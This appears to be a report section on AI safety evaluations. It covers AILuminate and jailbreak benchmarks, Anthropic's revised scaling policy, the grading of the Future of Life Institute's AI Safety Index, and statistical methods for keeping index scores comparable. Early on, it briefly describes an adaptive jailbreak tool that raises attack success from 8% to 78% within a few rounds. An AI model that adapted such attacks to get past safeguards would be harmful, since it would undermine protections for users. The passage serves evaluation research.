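AILuminate's grades mostly measure whether answers are harmless. A system that refused everything would be graded Excellent, which MLCommons recognizes as a limitation, though it considers such systems rare. The benchmark captures some of the third meaning because it tests complete systems, including their filters. The same Mistral Large model is graded Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its output. Stanford HAI reports the filtered version as Very Good, one grade higher than on MLCommons' own page. MLCommons may have updated the result, since it reserves the right to do so, but readers who see only the grade can't tell whether it did.

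Deliberate attacks are a better test of safeguards. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, which measures how far each model's safety score drops under attack. MLCommons reports that all 39 models it tested scored lower under attack. The benchmark can't yet be used to choose between products, because the results are anonymous and MLCommons warns that its evaluator still makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

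A fixed list of attacks will also make safeguards look stronger than they are. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval built a tool that adapts its prompts to the model it is attacking. In fewer than five rounds of adjustment, the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78%. Techniques that worked on one model were often less effective on others. A model may therefore resist every prompt on a public list but fail against prompts that an attacker has adapted to it over a few rounds.

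### When a developer revises its own commitments

When MLCommons raises the standard for a "Good" grade, it applies the same published rule to every company and gains little from any particular result. A developer that changes its own safety policy, by contrast, is changing a rule meant to restrain itself. It may have excellent reasons for the change, but outsiders can't assume that it does.

The clearest recent case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions set capability thresholds and listed the safeguards Anthropic needed before crossing them. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's safety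 goals, and on regular Risk Reports about its models.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests for dangerous capabilities, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models had overtaken the ones under study. Anthropic also said that a single company could not achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels without help from governments, which had been slow to act. It added that if only the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

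Chris Painter of METR told TIME that month that he saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He welcomed the emphasis on public reporting, but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold has the advantage that everyone can see when a company reaches it, even if the company set it slightly too high or too low.

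Anthropic's reasons support different parts of the revision. The ambiguity of the tests is a good argument for replacing them and for publishing a detailed risk assessment instead of a pass or fail result. It is a poor argument for dropping the pause, because uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold would seem to call for more caution. The case for dropping the pause therefore has to depend mostly on the argument about competitors.

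That argument is serious. A pause by one company could leave the most capable models in the hands of developers that care less about safety, without slowing them down. But the same was true when Anthropic made the original promise, since competitors were always likely to continue. The promise was valuable mainly because it would hold in that situation. Every other developer can also make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will ever pause.

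The immediate danger for an index is that a company can improve its record by promising less. If an indicator measures whether companies follow their own safety policies, a company that keeps a demanding promise gets the same point as one that replaced it with an easy promise. The organizers could save a dated copy of each policy and check the company's conduct against the version in force when it began training the model. They could then record separately whether a later revision removed a requirement, and whether the company announced the removal before or after it needed the exemption.

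## Expert grading as an alternative to fixed indicators

A panel of experts can mark a company down for weakening a promise even if no indicator mentions promises. In the AI Safety Index, indicators determine what evidence the experts read, but the experts decide how much each piece matters and what grade the company deserves.

### From evidence to a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute sorted its 37 indicators into six domains. Risk assessment covers how companies test their models for dangers. Current harms covers safety benchmarks, protections for users, incidents and military use. Safety frameworks covers companies' published rules for managing severe risks, and existential safety covers their preparations for systems that match or exceed human abilities. The other two domains are governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute focused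 on practices where it could find meaningful differences between companies. It left out others, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

The institute chose nine companies based on a public leaderboard of model performance and evidence that they were still investing in advanced models. It also required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

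Its staff then gathered evidence from system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews and news reports. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on subjects that companies rarely write about publicly, such as whistleblower protections, and five of the nine answered. The institute can't verify the companies' claims, so it assumes that their official reports are truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face incident in July.

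The staff arrange the evidence in grading sheets, which the institute publishes. One sheet describes how each company tested whether its flagship model helps with biological and chemical weapons. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are long, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only the words "Not Mentioned".

Seven outside experts in AI research and governance grade the companies. Each expert assesses the domains closest to their own field, gives every company one letter grade per domain, and may weight the indicators however they like. Their grading sheets include a scale with absolute standards, so in principle every company could earn an A or fail.

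The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0. A plus or minus moves a grade by about 0.3, so a C+ is 2.3 and a B- is 2.7. If three experts give a company B-, C+ and C for one domain, its domain score is the average, 2.33. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so existential safety, which has four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, which has ten.

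The published letter grades seem to be rounded down, so a company gets a letter only when its average reaches that letter's value. OpenAI got a C+ in Winter 2025 with a score of 2.31 and a C in Summer 2026 with 2.28, although 2.28 is much closer to 2.3 (C+) than to 2.0 (C). The Summer 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in its results table but a C+ in its text for the same score. The letters can make a tiny change look important, so the numerical scores are a better guide.

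### Four editions

The index has always had six domains, but almost everything else has changed:

| Edition | Indicators | Domains | Companies | Reviewers | Top grade | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | 6 | 6 | 7 | Anthropic, C | First edition |
| July 2025 (Summer) | 34 | 6 | 7 | 6 | – | DeepSeek added; two reviewers left and one joined |
| December 2025 (Winter) | 35 | 6 | 8 | 8 | Anthropic, C+ (2.67) | Alibaba Cloud added; two reviewers joined |
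| July 2026 (Summer) | 37 | 6 | 9 | 7 | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Mistral and two indicators added; two reviewers left and one joined |

The top grade for 2024 comes from the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, and the indicator count for Summer 2025 from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025).

The indicator counts don't show every change. The list grew by only one indicator between the two 2025 editions, but the Winter list includes whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, an indicator that can't have been on the Summer list. In 2026 the institute also gave reviewers summaries of new state laws in California, New York and Illinois as background. It told them that the summaries were not an official marking scheme, but a reviewer may well hold companies to a higher standard on a practice once a law requires it.

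The institute nevertheless encourages readers to compare editions. It presents the index as a way to track each company's practices over time, keeps most survey questions the same for this purpose, and prints each company's previous grade below the new one, with an arrow if the letter grade has changed. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the Winter 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) wrote that scores for current harms were "considerably down" on previous editions, partly because of incidents involving ChatGPT.

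In its discussion of limitations, the institute acknowledges that letting experts weight the indicators makes it harder to keep grades consistent across reviewers and domains. That discussion omits consistency between editions, which the arrows depend on.

### What a panel can do that a checklist can't

Suppose an index had a yes-or-no indicator for whether a company has published a safety framework. Five of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition have done so, so the indicator would separate 20 of the 36 possible pairs of companies, the most that any yes-or-no indicator could separate among nine. But it would give the five companies the same score regardless of how good their frameworks are.

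The panel gave the five companies with frameworks five different grades: B- for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta and D for xAI. Of the other four companies, two received D- and two received F. The grades therefore differ in 34 of the 36 possible pairs of companies. Some of these differences may come from chance disagreements between reviewers, but a panel can still distinguish between companies after they have all adopted the basic practice.

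An expert panel can also raise its expectations without anyone rewriting a list of indicators. In 2026 the reviewers criticized companies' published frameworks for rarely setting numerical thresholds and for leaving unclear who could stop a release. If companies fix these faults, the panel can look for evidence that the thresholds work. No company has yet earned more than a C+ overall, so scores are far from saturating, and the reviewers can prevent saturation by continuing to raise their expectations.

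Experts can also consider facts that a narrow indicator would miss. Meta's whistleblowing policy received reasonable marks for quality, but the reviewers lowered its grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases. Under a checklist, Meta might have earned the point for its policy regardless of how it treated employees who spoke up.

Letter grades can still have a floor effect. Six of the nine companies received an F for existential safety, so the grades in that domain separate only 20 of the 36 pairs of companies. A company that already has an F can't receive a lower grade, even if the panel's expectations rise.

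### When the same grade may mean different things

Anthropic's overall score moved from 2.67 to 2.66 between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, which suggests that nothing happened. In fact its grade changed in every domain. The Winter grades are from the Future of Life Institute:

| Domain | Anthropic, Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Summer 2026 | OpenAI, Winter 2025 | OpenAI, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
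| Risk assessment | B | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | B- | C- | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B- | B | C+ | C |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ | B | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |

The most puzzling change is in risk assessment, where both companies dropped two steps, from B to C+, although the six indicators stayed the same. The report doesn't describe any matching decline in their work. It says the leading companies "maintained documented evaluation processes", and quotes praise for the breadth of OpenAI's tests and the strength of some of Anthropic's.

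The reviewers may have come to expect more. One complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities". The panel also faulted every company for not subjecting the flagship models under review to human uplift trials, which test whether a model makes people better at causing harm. Six of the eight companies graded in both editions received lower grades for risk assessment, which is consistent with stricter grading. Google DeepMind's grade stayed the same and Meta's rose.

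But unchanged testing can also deserve a lower grade, because tests that ruled out a danger in a weaker model may not rule it out in a more capable one. Reviewers could then give a lower grade while applying the same standard, that testing should match the danger. An outsider can't tell from the letter grades alone whether this happened or the reviewers became stricter.

The evidence changed as well. Only OpenAI told the institute how its outside testing related to internal use of its models, and it said the testing did not finish until after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers understandably saw this as a weakness, but if other companies do the same and haven't said so, OpenAI may have lost marks for answering the question.

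In other cases, answering the institute's questions helps. Participation in the survey is itself an indicator, and the answers give reviewers more to credit. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), the press release for the Summer 2025 edition, attributed OpenAI's rise to second place to greater transparency, the publication of its whistleblowing policy, and its sharing of information for the index. A year later, Meta answered the survey after missing the Winter edition, while xAI failed to submit. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, and xAI's fell from C to D. Both companies changed in other ways, so the survey can't explain the whole difference, but a reader could easily mistake cooperation with the institute for better safety practice.

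Changes in the panel can have a similar effect. Suppose four reviewers grade a company's governance at 3.0, 3.0, 2.3 and 1.7, for an average of 2.5 and a C+. Before the next edition, the strictest reviewer leaves and the replacement gives 3.0. The average rises to about 2.8, a B-, although the company changed nothing and the other three reviewers gave the same grades as before.

Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI, all received D+ or lower in the first edition, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a post on an online forum. A year later, OpenAI had a C+. The rise is large enough that some real improvement seems likely, and OpenAI had published more. Its score then fell by 0.03, which is too small a drop to mean anything by itself.

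### Four weakened pledges

The institute reported in Summer 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic did so by revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewers noted that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust requirements based on what its competitors do, and that Google DeepMind has effectively voided pause commitments from earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

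The four indicators for safety frameworks had not changed, and only Google DeepMind's grade in that area fell, from C+ to C. Anthropic's rose from C+ to B-, Meta's rose from D+ to C-, and OpenAI's stayed at C+.

The reviewers may have thought that other improvements outweighed the lost pledges. They judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited it with outside reviews of its risk reports and a named officer responsible for the policy. They also praised Meta's analysis of how its models might cause harm. The indicators cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and none specifically concerns withdrawn commitments.

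Expectations can also fall. Once all the leading companies have dropped a promise, a reviewer may stop expecting a good framework to include it, and the best frameworks without it may start to look rather good. The absolute grading scale should prevent this, but experts judge what is achievable partly by what companies do.

Each company replaced a published pledge with a weaker one, which is a change in conduct that anyone can verify by comparing the two documents. The grades don't show this change, so the evidence for it comes from the documents and the reviewers' comments. For risk assessment, the grades fell without a reported decline in the leading companies' testing, so higher expectations are at least as plausible an explanation as worse conduct.

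Existential safety shows a similar mismatch. On the index's web page, the Future of Life Institute quotes the reviewer David Krueger calling the companies' "lack of progress" toward credible safety plans "scandalous". Yet the panel raised Anthropic and OpenAI from D to D+ in this domain. Krueger is only one of seven reviewers and may not have graded this domain, but the arrows alone would give a reader a very different impression from the comments.

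Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the panel's members share strong concerns about advanced AI, which will give some readers another reason to distrust the panel. If the panel were equally strict in every edition, all the grades would be lower, but the changes between editions would be unaffected. Changing strictness is a worse problem for anyone tracking progress, and people who worry about powerful AI have good reason to become stricter as it becomes more powerful.

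### How to tell whether the standard has moved

Essay examiners have the same difficulty, which testing specialists call rater drift. A common check is to mix essays from an earlier year into the current pile, without their old marks, and see whether today's examiners give them the same marks.

The institute could do this with its old grading sheets. Let *G*₁ and *G*₂ be the average grades of the old and new panels, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ the old and new evidence about a company. The published change is then the sum of two parts:

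*G*₂(*E*₂) − *G*₁(*E*₁) = [*G*₂(*E*₂) − *G*₂(*E*₁)] + [*G*₂(*E*₁) − *G*₁(*E*₁)]

The first bracket compares the company's old and new records by the present panel's standards. The second shows how differently the two panels judge the same record. The missing quantity is *G*₂(*E*₁), the grade the present panel would give the old record.

Anthropic's published scores are compatible with both an improved record and a flat one. If the 2026 panel had regraded the company's Winter 2025 evidence at 2.40, that would mean its record had improved by 0.26 while stricter standards had lowered its score by 0.27. If the panel had given the old evidence 2.67 again, the record would have been flat.

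The regrading would be only partly blind. The institute could remove names and dates, but an expert would probably recognize Anthropic's policy from its structure, and the old average grades are public. A reviewer who remembers that a company later abandoned a pledge may also give the original pledge less credit, and this hindsight would look like a stricter standard in the second bracket.

Even an imperfect, partial check would be worthwhile. The reviewers are volunteers, so asking them to regrade 35 indicators for eight companies would be unreasonable. Regrading three or four companies on risk assessment, where the unexplained drop makes the question most pressing, would take much less time. The institute's published method includes no such step. Since the evidence is public, another group could have its own experts grade both years' sheets, although their results would show changes in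 the evidence rather than drift in the institute's panel.

The institute keeps some reviewers from one edition to the next, which limits the effect of replacements. Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels, and six of the seven reviewers in Summer 2026 had also served in Winter 2025. But reviewers cover only some domains, so the published lists don't show whether the same people graded the same domain in both editions.

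Retaining reviewers would be more useful if the institute also published how much the returning reviewers' average had changed in each domain. If it published their new average next to the full panel's, anyone who knew how many reviewers had graded the domain could work out the single newcomer's grade, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Publishing only the change would avoid this problem. Readers still could not detect drift among the returning reviewers, who may all have become stricter over the same six months.

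Another useful figure is the spread between reviewers' grades, which the institute doesn't publish. Suppose four people grade a domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.5, somewhat more than one step on the letter scale. The standard error of their average is 0.5 / √4 = 0.25. For the difference between the averages of two such separate panels, it is about 0.35, so a one-step change could easily be chance. If the same reviewers graded both editions, some of their individual leanings would cancel out and the error would be smaller, but outsiders can't calculate it without the spread.

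The spread would also show where the experts disagree about what a grade means. On governance, the report says some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no one had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three received an F, which doesn't show this disagreement. The institute could publish the standard deviation and the number of reviewers for each domain without naming anyone.

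A more detailed marking scheme would make it harder for reviewers to raise or lower their standards without noticing. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes one with seven criteria, each with its own letter grade, and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. However, the more exactly a scheme describes what earns an A, the more easily companies can write their frameworks to match it. Once most of them had, someone would again need to revise the index's criteria.

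## Methods for keeping scores comparable when indicators change

An organizer who revises an index can handle the old scores in five main ways, which differ in what they require from the old index. Declaring a break between the old and new scores requires nothing. Recalculating the old scores requires the evidence behind them, and the other three methods require either some unchanged indicators or a year of scores under both the old and new indicator lists. Most of these methods come from economic statistics and school testing, which usually have far more data than an index of AI companies.

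### Declaring a break in series

The easiest method is to publish the new scores with a warning not to compare them with the old ones. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization, did this in 2012 with its Corruption Perceptions Index. The index combines surveys and expert assessments by other institutions into a score for how corrupt each country's public sector appears to be. Until 2011 the calculation used each country's rank within every source, so a country's score could change because other countries' ratings had changed. The 2012 method used the sources' actual scores instead.

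Transparency International's *Georgia 51st in 2012 Corruption Perceptions Index* (2012) describes the new results as "in no way comparable" with earlier ones, so Georgia's government couldn't cite its 51st place as evidence of progress since 2011. The index also changed its scale from 0–10 to 0–100, which probably prevented more mistakes than the warning did, because someone who sees a country go from 4 to 50 will suspect that the scale has changed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index kept its 100-point scale when it was revised, so its old and new scores look comparable even though most of the indicators are different.

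Transparency International asked the European Commission's research centre, the JRC, to check the new calculation, including how much the results depended on the treatment of missing data. The index passed, which is a good reason to trust the 2012 scores but doesn't show whether a country became less corrupt between 2011 and 2012. That information is permanently lost when an index declares a break between one year's scores and the next.

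A fresh start does not guarantee that later editions will be comparable with each other. *More on CPI changes over time or not* (2014) argues that yearly changes in a country's score still mean little, because the sources behind the index are probably not comparable from year to year. The AI Safety Index has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since four of its indicators rely on safety benchmarks. If a benchmark's makers replace its prompts, the evidence changes even though the institute's list of indicators stays the same.

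### Recalculating the past

Under the second method, organizers apply the new rules to the old evidence and publish a corrected history. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) does this for the Human Development Index. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) lists the four measures it combines: life expectancy, average years of schooling, expected years of schooling, and income per person. Each measure first becomes a number between 0 and 1:

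(actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

In the earliest editions, the minimum and maximum, called goalposts, were the lowest and highest values among countries at the time, so one country's progress could lower another's score. With goalposts of 40 and 80 years, a life expectancy of 60 gives 20/40 = 0.50. If the leading country then reaches 84, the same life expectancy gives 20/44 = 0.45. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* (1994) fixed the goalposts for life expectancy at 25 and 85 years. UNDP later went back to observed maximums, then fixed the maximums again in 2014.

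In 2010 UNDP also replaced the ordinary average of the results with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven development. A country with 0.9 for health, 0.9 for education and 0.3 for income would have scored 0.70 under the old formula. Under the new one it scores the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.62. A country with 0.7 in all three areas scores 0.70 under either formula. Scoop's *Analysis Shows Poor Countries Making Faster Gains* (2010) noted that the new rankings were not directly comparable with earlier ones.

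UNDP still has the underlying figures, so it can recalculate each country's past scores. UNDP (2014) warned readers not to compare that year's main results with those in earlier editions, and provided a separate table of trends from 1980 to 2013 based on consistent data. The latest table, UNDP's *Human Development Index trends, 1990–2023* (2025), shows Bulgaria rising from 0.706 to 0.845. Both figures come from the same calculation, so they can be compared.

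The disadvantage is that the values for past years keep changing. National and international agencies also correct their own data, so a country's value for 2000 can differ between two reports even if the formula is the same. Anyone who quotes a value has to say which report it came from. Recalculation also fails where the old evidence is missing. The 2025 table has no value for Georgia in 1990, and none for Saint Kitts and Nevis in either 1990 or 2000.

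Missing evidence is a much bigger problem for a transparency index. If the organizers only drop, reweight or merge indicators, they can recalculate earlier results from the old scores. For example, they could calculate 2024 results for the merged indicator on a model's basic properties fairly accurately by checking which companies had earned all five of the old points.

If researchers split an indicator, raise its scoring bar or add a new one, they have to rescore past years using what companies had published at the time. Archived web pages and company reports make this partly possible. But a company may have left information out of an old document only because nobody had asked for it. Companies also gained points in 2025 by replying to the researchers' first scores, and researchers can no longer have that exchange with them about 2023. The recalculated scores for earlier years would therefore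 probably be too low, making companies appear to have improved more than they did.

### Keeping a fixed core

An index can also keep some indicators permanently, report a separate score for them, and change the rest as needed. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests schoolchildren in the United States, takes this approach. The content of its main test changes as teaching changes, so that it covers what pupils should know now. A separate long-term trend test has stayed largely the same since the early 1970s and shows whether pupils are better or worse than earlier pupils at a fixed set of skills.

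A company index wouldn't need two tests, because it could publish a subscore for a core of unchanged indicators. But the core would have to be reasonably large. The transparency index kept nine indicators in 2025, so a single point would move its core score by 11 percentage points. The core can also saturate or become obsolete. Whether a company reports serious incidents, for instance, will probably stay relevant longer than whether it names its web crawler.

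The Aid Transparency Index has kept many of its indicators through several revisions, although it has no separate core set of indicators. Publish What You Fund, a campaign group, uses it to score large aid donors on what they publish about their spending and projects. Much of the scoring is automatic, because most donors publish data in a shared machine-readable format, the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) standard.

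| Edition | Main changes | Comparison with earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few indicators added, most kept | Individual donors with 2011 |
| 2013 | 39 indicators, mostly old, with marks now depending on file format | Movements in rank only |
| 2018 | Cut from 39 indicators to 35, with new weights and larger samples | Partial, where the tests stayed similar |
| 2020 | A few small changes | Direct |
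| 2024 | Four indicators updated, and a penalty for out-of-date data | Direct |
| 2026 | Timeliness measured over 24 months instead of 12 | Direct |

Publish What You Fund's *2012 Aid Transparency Index* (2012) said that readers could compare donors with the year before because most indicators had not changed. Most indicators also stayed in the next revision, but Publish What You Fund's *Changes to the 2013 Aid Transparency Index* (2013) warned that absolute scores would be hard to compare. The new scoring rules took file format into account, so a donor that published only PDF files could earn at most a third of the marks on 22 of the 39 indicators and half on another 13. Even with full marks on the other four, it could score no more than 46% if all indicators counted equally. The old rules ignored file format, so the same documents could have earned far more. An indicator therefore belongs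 in a fixed core only if both its name and its scoring rules stay the same.

Organizers may have good reasons to raise an indicator's standard. According to the Center for Global Development's *QuODA methodology 2018* (2018), an index of the quality of aid raised some of its standards between its first two editions because most donors had passed the minimum. But for comparing scores across editions, an indicator with a higher standard is a new indicator.

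Comparing ranks instead of scores doesn't solve the problem, because changing the indicators can also change the ranks. Publish What You Fund suggested in 2013 that readers could still follow donors' relative positions, but the same announcement predicted that donors using PDFs would slip down the ranking. A donor could lose ten places without withdrawing any documents. Ranks also depend on how others score. In UNDP's trends table, Brunei fell 12 places between 2015 and 2023, though its score barely changed (0.839 to 0.837).

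Publish What You Fund's *2018 Aid Transparency Index Guidelines* (2017) lists the weights before and after the 2018 revision for eight indicators on donors' plans and commitments, such as annual reports and audits. Together they were worth 23.3 points out of 100 in 2016 and 15 in 2018, so a donor with full marks on all eight got 8.3 fewer points from them for the same documents. The effect of the weights is easy to remove, since anyone with the indicator scores can apply the same weights to both years. The guidelines allowed a partial comparison of this kind for tests that had stayed similar, but only for data in the IATI standard. Other comparisons would have required a new manual survey.

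The guidelines also suggested looking at the index's five categories, each 20 points wide. A donor that fell from "good" to "fair" could have lost 20 points, too many to attribute to the method alone. However, a donor that slipped from 61 to 59 would also change category, so a change of category is a poor guide to how much a donor has changed.

Publish What You Fund has since preferred small revisions. Its *2026 Aid Transparency Index Technical Paper* says that changes are gradual so that readers can make credible comparisons with earlier scores. The changes for the 2020 edition, described in its *What's Under the Bonnet … Getting into our Index Methodology* (2019), are typical. Publish What You Fund made minor changes to a few tests, renamed the indicator on capital spending "budget alignment", and added a test to it.

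This policy makes consecutive editions easier to compare, but small changes add up. If each of six revisions lowers donors' scores by two points, a donor whose practices stay the same loses 12 points, yet no edition is marked as a break in the series.

Tilley and Jenkins (2024), in *Aid Transparency Index 2024*, argue that because the average score rose from 61.8 in 2022 to 64.4 in 2024 despite stricter requirements, donors must have improved by at least that much. This follows if every change made points harder to earn, but some changes made them easier to earn, according to Publish What You Fund's *2024 Aid Transparency Index* (2023). For example, equity investments no longer needed a planned end date, and donors no longer needed a strategy for every country where they spend very little.

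The new penalty for out-of-date data probably mattered more than these exemptions, since it affects every indicator scored on IATI data. But 34 of the 50 donors had data no more than a month old and were not penalized. The conclusion is probably right, but it depends on the balance between several changes that nobody has measured separately.

The claim that these are the highest scores ever is harder to defend, because it compares scores across the breaks of 2013 and 2018. Even the recent trend is unclear. Tilley and Jenkins describe 2022 as part of a gradual improvement, whereas Devex's *Aid Transparency Index finds a worrying U-turn* (2022) reported that transparency had fallen slightly, for the first time in the index's history. Publish What You Fund had reviewed its method between the 2020 and 2022 editions, so stricter tests might explain a small fall. A separate score for the unchanged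 indicators could have shown whether transparency had in fact fallen.

Scores changed more in 2026. *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise* (Forster, 2026) reports that Germany's main aid agencies fell by 15.5 points and Britain's foreign ministry by 13.9. The indicators were the same as in 2024, and Forster traces the falls mainly to missing budgets, strategies and objectives, so most of the decline is probably real, though the longer period for measuring timeliness may account for some of it.

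Forster also compares the US State Department's score with the 2024 score of USAID, the American aid agency, and finds a drop of 23.5 points. The State Department's score fell by 6.0 points. The larger figure makes sense as a description of American aid, since the State Department is now the only US agency in the index, but it doesn't measure how much the department changed. Scores are comparable over time only if the organizations stay consistent as well as the indicators.

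Comparing scores on a fixed core of indicators also requires access to the detailed results. Publish What You Fund now charges organizations to take part fully in its index. Its *Aid Transparency Index verification and review process* explains that major donors that don't pay are still scored and ranked, but the public sees only their overall and component scores. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a core score for those donors, no matter how many indicators stay the same.

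### Double scoring and chaining

Publish What You Fund could measure the effect of its new timeliness rule by double scoring the 2026 data, once over 12 months and once over 24. Statisticians can then use the year scored under both methods to chain the old and new series together. They do much the same with consumer prices when a new product replaces one that is no longer sold.

In this invented example, a company gets both scores in the first year and only the new one in the second:

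| | Old indicators | New indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 58 | 45 |
| Year 2 | – | 41 |

A reader who compares 58 with 41 sees a fall of 17 points. The first row shows that 13 of these come from the change of indicators, because the company scored 13 points lower on the new list in the same year. To link the second year to the old series, one can add the change in the new score to the old score:

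58 + (41 − 45) = 54

Alternatively, one can assume that the two scores change in proportion:

58 × 41/45 = 52.8

The company's fall on the old scale is therefore an estimated 4 points by addition or 5.2 by ratio. Finding the true figure would require scoring the company on the old list for the second year. The company might have withdrawn information that only the old indicators covered, which would lower its score on the old list but not on the new one.

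Linked scores can also fall outside the 0 to 100 range. If a company scores 97 on the old list and 80 on the new one, then improves to 86 on the new list, its linked score is 103 by addition and 104 by ratio. Capping it at 100 would hide part of the improvement. Addition is safer for scores out of 100 because the ratio method can exaggerate gains from scores near zero. If a company scores 12 on the old list and 2 on the new one, then rises to 8, its linked score is 18 by addition but 48 by ratio, because the ratio method quadruples the old score along with the new one. A 6-point gain on the new list doesn't justify concluding that the company now meets nearly half of the old one.

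Linked scores work for tracking one company over time but not for ranking several. Suppose a second company scored 50 on the old list and 48 on the new one in the first year. In the second year, both companies score 41 on the new list, but linking by addition gives the second company 43 and the first 54. The 11-point difference is left over from the old list, so an organizer who publishes linked scores should keep them out of the current ranking.

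The overlap year has to be a fair test of both lists, which is difficult when companies change what they disclose in response to the questions. Publish What You Fund scores donors twice in each edition and gives them time between the rounds to improve. In 2024 it introduced a test of whether donors name the recipients of their payments, and ten donors scored zero in the first round and then between 55% and 100% in the second. If the overlap score had come from the first round, most of the next edition's increase would have looked like a change in openness over two years, even though the donors made the change within a few months, after a reminder.

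Scores on the old list, by contrast, can fall once a company learns that an indicator will be dropped, because it has less reason to keep meeting it. An overlap score that is too low on the new list makes later linked scores too high, while an old score that has already fallen makes them too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. It would be better to score both lists under the same rules and at the same stage, preferably before announcing which indicators will be dropped.

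Double scoring also takes more work. The 2025 transparency index kept only nine indicators unchanged, so the team would have had to score 13 companies on the other 91 old ones, or 1,183 extra decisions even without a second scorer. Scoring a random sample of the old indicators would reduce the work but make the link between old and new scores less precise. Linking the versions was easier when the American school test's long-term trend test changed in 2004, because the organizers could give the old version to some pupils and the new one to others. With only 13 companies, an index team has to score each of them on both lists.

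#### The same model on two tests

Measures of AI capability have an advantage here, since researchers can often run an old model on a new test. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision in January 2026 that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, including these four:

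| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

No single adjustment would convert METR's old time horizon estimates into the new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had about 2.1 times the time horizon of GPT-5 on the old tasks but only 1.5 times on the new ones. If METR had scored just one model on both sets of tasks and applied its ratio of new to old estimates to the other models, some of the converted estimates would have been badly wrong.

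Part of the difference is chance. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes before the revision and 170 to 729 minutes afterwards, so a change from 289 to 320 minutes is well within the uncertainty. The old tasks were especially poor for estimating the upper limit of the model's time horizon. When METR first published the estimate, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* explained that there were too few long tasks and that a true horizon above 20 hours would be surprising.

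METR also ran the old tasks on both the old and the new software, which helps separate the effects of the two changes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the new software lowered the estimate from 289 to 270 minutes, and the new tasks then raised it to 320. For o3, the software lowered it from 94 to 78 minutes, and the tasks raised it to 121. The separation is imperfect, however. On the new tasks, o3 scored 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, so the software's effect apparently depended on the tasks or was partly due to chance.

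METR didn't re-estimate the values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because doing so would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. It joined their old values to the new series without adjusting them. The resulting trend since 2019 has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. But the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks. If the estimates for the older models would have fallen by a similar proportion, the long-run doubling time is shorter than 196 days.

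The revision did change the more recent trend, shortening the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR believes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised measure reflects a slightly different trend. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, offers both series, so readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of tasks. By the month after the revision, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

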